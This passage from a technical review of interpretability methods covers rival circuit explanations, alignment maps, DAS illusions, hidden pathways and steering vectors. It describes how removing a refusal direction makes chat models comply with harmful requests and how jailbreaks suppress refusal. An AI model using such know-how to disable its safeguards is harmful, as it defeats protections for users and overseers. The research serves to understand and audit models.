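Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they removed parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. In the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for mappings from each algorithm to groups of neurons that gave perfect IIA. They found 159, with at least one for each algorithm.

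As the size of each hidden layer increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

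These counts may overstate the problem in practice. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the totals are not counts of different algorithms. Their test for circuits also uses only outputs, so it cannot distinguish between working copies of the same component.

The IIA results are harder to dismiss, but XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers sometimes added. This gives only sixteen pairs of base and source inputs for telling the algorithms apart. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

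The problem persisted in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a whole language model, so it is unclear how many rival explanations a typical finding about such models would have.

### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers had a similar argument before interpretability researchers did. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the machine passes through A, B, A, B over four minutes. A rock is in a slightly different physical state each minute, which we can number 1 to 4. If we define A as "state 1 or 3" and B as "state 2 or 4", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine.

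John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the program's structure. If these arguments are right, the claim that a system runs a particular algorithm explains nothing, because it is true of every system.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock. A machine runs a program only if it would also make the right transitions from states it never entered. Nothing guarantees that the rock would have moved to "B" from a different state that also counts as "A".

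Interchange interventions meet this demand because they put a network into combinations of states that no ordinary run produces. But Sutter and colleagues' maps pass those tests. Chalmers had anticipated a version of this problem when he showed that a system can satisfy the demand for a great many automata if it keeps a record of its inputs, has a spare dial and gives the right outputs. A network's activations contain such a record, since each input leaves a unique fingerprint in them.

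Chalmers's remedy was to require that a program's state have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. The hand-built network for the equality task meets this requirement because it has four neurons for L and another four for R. An alignment map that mixes all the neurons together before dividing them up seems to violate the intent of the requirement. But if "parts" had to mean neurons, the two neurons that hold L − R and L + R would violate it too, even though L is easy to recover from them. Networks need a rule that allows simple mixtures of neurons but excludes maps that do the computation themselves.

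Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this research to the philosophical debate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation, and argue that the best way to make progress on these issues is to look at generalisation and prediction.

### Limiting what the map can do

The simplest rule is to allow only linear maps. One reason for this rule is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read a variable stored along a direction in a single step. If extracting L from the activations takes an eight-layer network, the next layer probably couldn't use L.

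But some networks may take several layers to decode a variable, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of non-linear representations, including in recurrent networks that store sequences. The failure of a linear map therefore doesn't show that the variable is absent. A linear map can also succeed without describing the network, since some of the linear maps reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy. If a model gets 80% of answers right without any intervention, but the claim that it runs a correct algorithm gets an IIA of 95%, the map must have supplied some of that success.

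Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. For example, they could report how maps of increasing power score on both the trained network and random ones. Suppose a linear map scores 90% on the trained network and 55% on random ones, while an eight-layer map scores 100% on both. The linear map's lower score is much better evidence that training produced the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes follow the same logic.

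This works well when the gap is large, but researchers have not agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. If one algorithm scores 90% with a linear map and another scores 97% with a small non-linear map, researchers have no principled way to say which the network runs. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same dispute arose over probes and that nobody settled it.

Strictly limiting the maps would not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. They mapped whole neurons to logic gates, with no learned transformation in between, and incompatible explanations still got perfect scores. Researchers can rule these out only by using more varied inputs and testing combinations of components, or by requiring an explanation to account for everything the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest the second option, because full causal abstraction requires researchers to justify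 leaving a component out.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that recognises individual inputs should fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. IIA was low on the new names. The map had learned something about the names in its training data instead of a general way to identify the giver.

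The new inputs have to differ from the training examples in something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant. Holding back a random share of the data is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues measured all their high scores, including those for random networks, on examples that the maps had not seen. In the equality task, researchers could train the map on numbers up to 50 and test it on larger ones. For refusals, they could learn a "danger" variable from requests about explosives and swap it between requests about poisons.

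Generalisation is the most promising of these tests, because a map can't pass it just by storing answers. It also fits how people want to use an explanation, which is to predict what a model will do in cases they have not tried. If a map fails, the network may not run the algorithm, or it may run it while the map fits details specific to the training examples. Success supports the algorithm only over the range of inputs tested, and it does not exclude a rival algorithm that makes the same predictions there.

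### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses the easier question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. It responds to Méloux and colleagues' findings by comparing whole families of networks instead of single circuits. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

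Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva create variants of each one by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If $q$ is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is at least as close, their score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2q - 1|.$$

If the two networks run the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

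Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They turned each program into 100 transformers, each at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected looser similarity between algorithms.

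Earlier researchers had found one circuit for the indirect-object task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that runs the same algorithm. However, two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva can only speculate about the reason.

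The method cannot identify the shared algorithm. It requires researchers to know which components are irrelevant, since altering a relevant one could produce a variant that runs a different algorithm. It also faces the dilemma about maps. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into the other's, and they acknowledge that this may suit some representations badly. If they allowed every possible alignment between networks and algorithms, Sutter and colleagues' theorem would apply, and almost any network could count as implementing almost any algorithm for the task.

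## Can an intervention give the right answer by a route the model does not use?

DAS, the method that learns which part of an activation to patch, can find a direction that produces the predicted answers, even on new inputs, through a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary runs. This can happen in a network with only three hidden units.

### Two units that do nothing alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that returns whatever number it receives. It computes three hidden units from the input $x$ and combines them into the output $y$:

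$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also copies the input but is inert, because its weight in the output is zero. The second unit has a large weight but is dormant, because its activation is zero for every input.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, and a researcher patches different parts of the source's hidden state into the base run:

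| Part patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, the researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0). A state's position along this direction depends on the sum of the first two units, which is 1 in the base run and 3 in the source run. To raise the sum by 2, the patch adds 1 to each of these two units. The second unit is now 1, a value it never has naturally, and it contributes twice its value to the output. The result is 3, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

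The effect requires both units, because the inert unit makes the value along the direction differ between the two inputs and the dormant unit lets a change along the direction affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction between the real route and the illusory one is artificial in this small network. The same hidden states can be described using the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1), which are also at right angles to one another. In this description, (1, 1, 0) carries the input to the output, (1, −1, 2) is inert and (1, −1, −1) is dormant. The third unit is a mix of the last two, so it is now the illusory route. Calling it the real route therefore assumes that the units, rather than these directions, are the network's parts. In a transformer, a similar change of description would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and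 the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think this would give worse explanations, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for this effect in a language model, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the indirect-object task. In that circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

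The researchers used DAS to find a direction in that MLP's hidden activations that would make GPT-2 behave as if the two names had swapped places. They trained another direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, which the later heads read. They then measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other each patch removed. A result of 100% means the lead is gone, and anything higher means the wrong name is ahead on average.

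| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the correct name's lead, but most of this effect disappears without the direction's inert part. Replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly increases the lead. The direction in the residual stream works almost as well without the part that the main name-moving heads cannot read. It also closely matches the separately calculated direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. DAS can therefore find either a direction that the model uses or one that it doesn't.

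An MLP has many of the inert dimensions that make the illusion possible. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix turns into 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

The problem did not show up in tests on sentences with different names, objects and templates from the training ones. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

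They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the inert part of that direction. They also showed that in many layers, ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing a model's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention. This could explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

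Another interpretation is that the MLP contains meaningful signals that cancel out. In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 2 and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 2, so patching along both leaves it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues consider this interpretation possible but unlikely for GPT-2. They argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

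In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. The third unit in the small network is an example, because we can write it as a mix of an inert and a dormant direction. Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions.

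Their objection means that splitting a direction into inert and dormant parts does not prove that it is illusory. But anyone who concluded from the learned direction that the layer 8 MLP passes later heads information about where the names are would still have to explain why replacing the entire MLP activation has a small effect opposite to the one expected.

### States that no input produces

No input gives the small network the hidden state (2, 1, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching often creates states that a network would never reach by itself.

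Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. If a researcher combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, if researchers try enough combinations, some will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the numbers being swapped. In real models, they also found that DAS, adding the difference between two averages, and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

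An unnatural state is harmless if what makes it unnatural does not matter to the claim. If later layers ignore a certain direction, moving the activation along it cannot change the answer. A later layer might also use only a number's sign, so changing 2 to 5 would make no difference even if 5 never occurred naturally in that context. But a change that does not affect the final answer might still affect an intermediate layer, which would matter for a claim about that layer.

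The harmful case is a *hidden pathway*, which is silent on natural inputs but affects the answer after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a network that reads a state of four numbers and answers A if the sum of three units is above zero, and B otherwise. The third unit is active only if the first two numbers have a larger sum than the last two. To turn B states into A states, a researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state:

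| State | Four numbers | Three units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

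Both edits change the answer to A. But for the first kind of B state, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive in every natural A state. If the researcher moves the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are inactive and the answer changes back to B.

The same edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, and a signal from elsewhere. When that signal is 0.5, the first edited state gives A, as intended. When it is 0.8, the edited state gives C, although every natural state would still give A or B. A test that used only the weaker signal would miss this.

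To reduce such risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones. For example, if a patch is supposed to change L to False and leave R True, the result should resemble the average activation on inputs where L is False and R is True. In an experiment on a seven-billion-weight language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on new classes. But they caution that a smaller distance from natural activations does not rule out hidden pathways, and they could not give a general method for separating harmful unnatural states from harmless ones.

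### Planting a wrong route on purpose

Researchers can't easily test such a method on an ordinary model, because they don't know which interventions succeeded by the wrong route. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deal with this by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). They ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations, which differed in features such as the model, the task and the kind of pathway.

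One task was to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In most configurations, the researchers added 24 units to a later layer, each of which computes

$$a = \max(0,\ r - b),$$

where $r$ is the model's activation along some direction and $b$ is a threshold slightly above the highest value of $r$ on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore silent until an intervention pushes $r$ past the threshold. When an intervention produced the intended answer, the researchers switched the planted units off and ran it again. If the answer changed back, the original success had depended on the wrong route.

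Liu and Chen tested whether two common measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones could detect these wrong-route successes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, no score exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, the scores were 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that worked by the wrong route tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. A possible reason is that a small change to the activation can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

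A test further along in the network worked better. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, Liu and Chen recorded its range of activity on natural prompts that led to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay in that range, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{lead after the intervention} - \text{lead with neurons kept in range}}{\text{typical natural lead}}.$$

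Suppose an intervention makes "she" lead "he" by 4, but only by 1 when the neurons are kept within their usual range, and the typical lead without an intervention is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so the unusual activity added as much to the lead as the model's entire typical lead.

This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at detecting interventions that gave the right answer by a route the model does not use, when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons beyond their ranges. The result is partly built in, because the test is designed to detect this kind of activity, and Liu and Chen treat it as a sanity check.

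A pathway is harder to detect when it spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual. For example, two neurons might each reach 2 on natural prompts, but never at the same time. On the three larger models, the detection scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving each layer's activations closer to similar natural ones before checking the ranges raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. But on the pronoun task the scores were 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, so the problem remains unsolved.

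Liu and Chen also tested whether DAS would find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, the pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. DAS used them much less on GPT-2's verb task, where the model's own signal was strong. So when a planted pathway was easier to use, a high IIA was not evidence that DAS had found the natural mechanism.

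In GPT-2, nearly all the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on the planted pathways. A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in 87–89% of cases. But when the researchers stopped DAS from using the main directions that carried the genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes came through the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

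Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. With ordinary patching, DAS and adding the difference between averages, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 on the downstream test. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using its usual direction or the direction along which activations vary most. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes scored above 1. The model probably carries the genuine signal in more directions than the researchers excluded.

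In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1 under the same restriction. These successes may have used a route the model does not normally use, but nobody knows which mechanism produced them. Forcing neurons back into range can also cause later layers to compensate, which would distort the score. The successes also came from a search that the researchers had kept away from the direction it would otherwise have found, so they do not suggest that a third of ordinary DAS results in Qwen are wrong.

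The low rates in the other models also don't rule out every hidden pathway. With planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations. The test could also miss routes through attention, because it examined only MLP neurons at the last position in the text.

### When a part moves the output more than the whole

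Another warning sign is a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. On the CausalGym benchmark, for example, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in their preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* that the extra effect comes largely from how researchers train DAS.

Suppose changing the input moves an activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. The output rises fastest along (1, 1), and suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between that and (1, 0). Patching along this direction moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by 1.207. The rest of the original change is (0.146, −0.354), which lowers the output by 0.207. Patching along the learned direction has more effect than patching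 the whole activation because it leaves out the part of the change that lowers the output.

This doesn't mean the learned direction isolates the relevant concept more cleanly. The input changed only the first number, but the patch changed the second as well. If the output depended only on the second number, patching the whole activation would have no effect, but patching the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would raise the output by 0.5. The first number would then be inert and the second dormant, which is the combination Makelov, Lange and Nanda described.

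Tanyel and Ayvaz also show how large the extra effect can be. If $\theta$ is the angle between the change in the activation and the direction that the output reads, then approximately

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of any one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole activation}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.207, as in the example. In the two-answer tasks they studied, the median angle just before the output was about 80 degrees, at which a single direction can have more than three times the effect of the whole activation.

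Training determines how much of this range DAS uses. Researchers usually train DAS to make the desired answer more probable, so a direction that moves the output too far can score better than one that reproduces the network's own effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Across fourteen models, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect, from the same starting points, the result was typically within about 3% of the target.

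Perhaps the whole activation has a smaller effect because it also contains a second change that counteracts the first. For instance, CausalGym's pairs for testing grammatical number may replace "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still had a larger effect than the whole activation in all 84 combinations of model and task.

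Earlier in the network, patching DAS's direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared in six small models. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review and had to judge the film "great" or "terrible". Patching the whole activation at the review's verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of rewording the review to make it negative, while patching DAS's direction there produced 86%. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess effect inside the networks too.

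Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word, even where patching the whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the total excess fell by 58%, while the total effect of patching whole activations fell by only 10%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose a reporting check that uses the whole activation as a reference, together with software that calculates the values. For a learned direction at one place in the network, their test works as follows:

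1. Measure the effect of patching the direction.
2. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, alone or alongside another place in the same layer, to allow for parts that work only together.
3. Repeat the patch along the learned direction with later attention patterns held fixed.
4. If the whole activation has a clear effect, report how many times larger the learned effect is. If only the learned direction has a clear effect, which is also significantly larger than that of the whole activation, report the result as "off-route".

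About 4,300 of the places in the six models were off-route for DAS. The median effect at these places was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, but one in ten effects exceeded 43%.

### How common is the problem?

Unnatural states and inflated effects seem to be common, at least with DAS as researchers usually train it. Successes that depend on an entirely wrong route appear much rarer, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Liu and Chen's rate of under 1% is compatible with the thousands of off-route places that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. Liu and Chen counted only interventions that both changed the answer and relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, while Tanyel and Ayvaz counted much smaller effects, including those that ran through attention.

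The low rate doesn't count against the prediction by Makelov, Lange and Nanda either. They expected misleading directions in the hidden activations of MLPs, but Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already recommended running DAS. Every update to a position's activations passes through the residual stream, so it is harder for a patch there to create an extra route alongside the real one.

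The available checks also detect different problems. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction gives an output of 3, the same as patching the whole hidden state, so comparing the two would not expose the problem. In GPT-2, patching the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), although other evidence suggests that the model does use that direction. An inflated effect is therefore a reason to distrust the size of a result, but it doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't use the route.

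Suppose a researcher finds a direction in an MLP that makes a chat model refuse requests. They could first check whether the effect remains after removing the direction's inert part, and whether patching the whole MLP also changes refusals. If both are true, they could repeat the intervention while keeping later neurons within their natural ranges and holding attention patterns fixed. If the effect then disappears, it would need further investigation, because these limits can also disturb the model's own mechanism. If the effect remains, that is better evidence that the intervention works by a route the model naturally uses, but it could still depend on an unnatural combination of neurons that each look normal.

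## When does steering support an explanation, and when is it only control?

Unlike an activation copied from another run, a steered activation may not resemble any state the model would otherwise reach. Steering often still changes behaviour reliably, but researchers need further tests before concluding that the model represents the concept they named the vector after.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

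Researchers usually make a steering vector by comparing average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, a method called difference-in-means. If $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and token, the vector is

$$v = \text{average of } h \text{ over the first set} - \text{average of } h \text{ over the second},$$

and steering at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for polite replies and (1, 1) for curt ones. The steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (2, 0). At a strength of 1, it turns an activation of (1.5, 4) into (3.5, 4), whose first number is close to the polite average. At a strength of 10, the result is (21.5, 4), which is far outside both sets of activations. Researchers usually choose the strength by trying several and keeping one that works, so the method does not guarantee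 a realistic activation.

Researchers can also remove a direction. If $u$ is the vector scaled to a length of 1, they compute

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which sets the activation's position along that direction to zero. In the example, (1.5, 4) becomes (0, 4). Zero sounds neutral, but here it is further from the polite average than the curt average is, so removal can also produce an unusual state.

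### The refusal direction

The best-known steering vector controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the fixed tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then computed a difference-in-means vector for each combination of layer and token. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to select the vector that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

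The researchers then tested the chosen vector on new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the vector's direction at every layer and token made refusals much rarer. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally answered. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

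Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The experiments are strong evidence that it controls refusal, but they do not show whether it represents refusal or harmfulness, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. The yoga reply fits either interpretation. The vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, in which case the model's explanation was accurate, or it may have caused the refusal directly, and the model then gave its usual reason for refusing.

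Later research suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represented the request as harmful.

Nor does refusal seem to depend on only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed. They found whole cones of such directions. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two edges of a cone, then every mixture

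$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \geq 0,$$

also controls refusal, unless both amounts are zero.

Two directions at right angles may still belong to the same mechanism, because removing one can change the activity along the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on the others, and again found several. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But they trained the directions to control refusal, so, as with DAS, some may work by a route the model doesn't normally use.

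*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind gave a different direction, and the directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. However, steering with any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that the kinds share a core set of features and that other features affect the style of each refusal.

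### What would show that the model represents refusal?

Joshi and colleagues write the result of a steering experiment as the finding that

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := h + \alpha v))$$

varies with $\alpha$, where $y$ is the behaviour. On the causal ladder this is evidence about interventions, so it shows that $v$ is a control knob but does not support the stronger claim that the model "has a refusal variable". The vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut.

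They list three kinds of evidence that would support the stronger claim. The vector should still work on other kinds of input, and its effects should be specific. Ideally, interventions on it should also combine correctly with the model's other computations, as they would if the vector corresponded to a variable in an algorithm the model runs.

How precisely researchers need to identify the variable depends on what they want to do with it. Changing a single fact requires isolating one element, but Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the subspace shared by a group of related concepts may be enough for steering.

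Nobody knows exactly what later layers should do with a refusal vector, so it is difficult to test whether the vector combines correctly with other computations. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a task whose rules they know.

### An edited value that the next step uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained language models to track a changing state. The task had two versions, based on the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$. The $D_8$ version is equivalent to following a square card as someone gives it quarter turns and flips it over. The card has eight possible positions. Counting the moves of each type narrows these to two, half a turn apart, and the order of the moves determines which of the two is correct. For example, a quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn from where the same moves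 in reverse order would leave it. A "hidden bit", 0 or 1, records which of the two positions the card is in.

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to write down the full state after every move. In the test, the researchers supplied a correct written record up to some point and then changed the activation at the token that stated the current hidden bit. They left the written token alone. To make the edit, they calculated the model's average activation for the current state $s$ and for the state $\tilde{s}$ with the opposite hidden bit. They then moved the activation by the difference between these averages, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace that they call the register:

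$$h' = h + \Pi(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for a state and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the register.

If the model computes from the register, it should apply the next move to the edited state, even though the text still shows the original. Its prediction of the next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$. Edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or in directions outside the register, produced a match about 2% of the time.

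The edit might still have pushed the model towards a particular answer without changing the state it was working from. The *move-swap control* tests for this. Suppose the edited state should lead to a 1 if the next move is a turn and a 0 if it is a flip. The researchers keep the edited state and swap the turn for a flip. A model that is only being pushed towards 1 will still answer 1, but a model that uses the edited state will change its answer to 0. The models gave the answer that fitted the move in the prompt more often than the answer for the other move, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$, whereas a model that ignored the edited state would show no gap.

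Another check tests whether the edit supplies the answer directly. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so an activation copied from another run may already contain that run's next state. Shih and colleagues therefore copied activations from runs where the next move led to a different answer. The models followed the move in the current prompt in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$, and gave the copied run's answer in the rest.

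In both groups, reversing the current hidden bit always reverses the next one, whatever the move, so an edit that simply made the model reverse its answer would also pass the move-swap control. The edits are unlikely to work this way, because the one that changes a 0 to a 1 is the exact opposite of the one that changes a 1 to a 0, and both would have to make the model reverse its answer.

The edits also had lasting effects when the model wrote the record itself. In $D_8$, it followed the edited state in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps. In $Q_8$, it applied even the first move to the edited state in only 66% of cases. A second model, Mistral-7B, matched the edited state on 93% and 94% of predictions in the original test.

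Two comparison models show that a model may not use a value even when a probe can read it. One had no training on the task, and the other had learned to give only the final state. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly from all three Qwen models, since the bit was written in the text. But editing the bit affected the next state in the expected way only in the model that had learned to write every intermediate state, while the other two stayed at chance. This is good evidence that one model uses the value as a state and the others do not, although the task is artificial and the model was explicitly trained to write the state down.

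### The same answer from a much larger push

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works in the same way. They used *function vectors*, which Todd and colleagues introduced to make a model perform a task such as translation. To build one, researchers give a model ten worked examples, such as "dog → perro", followed by a new word. They also prepare a shuffled prompt in which the examples have the wrong answers. They then find the attention heads whose outputs most improve the answer when inserted into the model's run on the shuffled prompt. The function vector is based on these heads' average output over many correct prompts.

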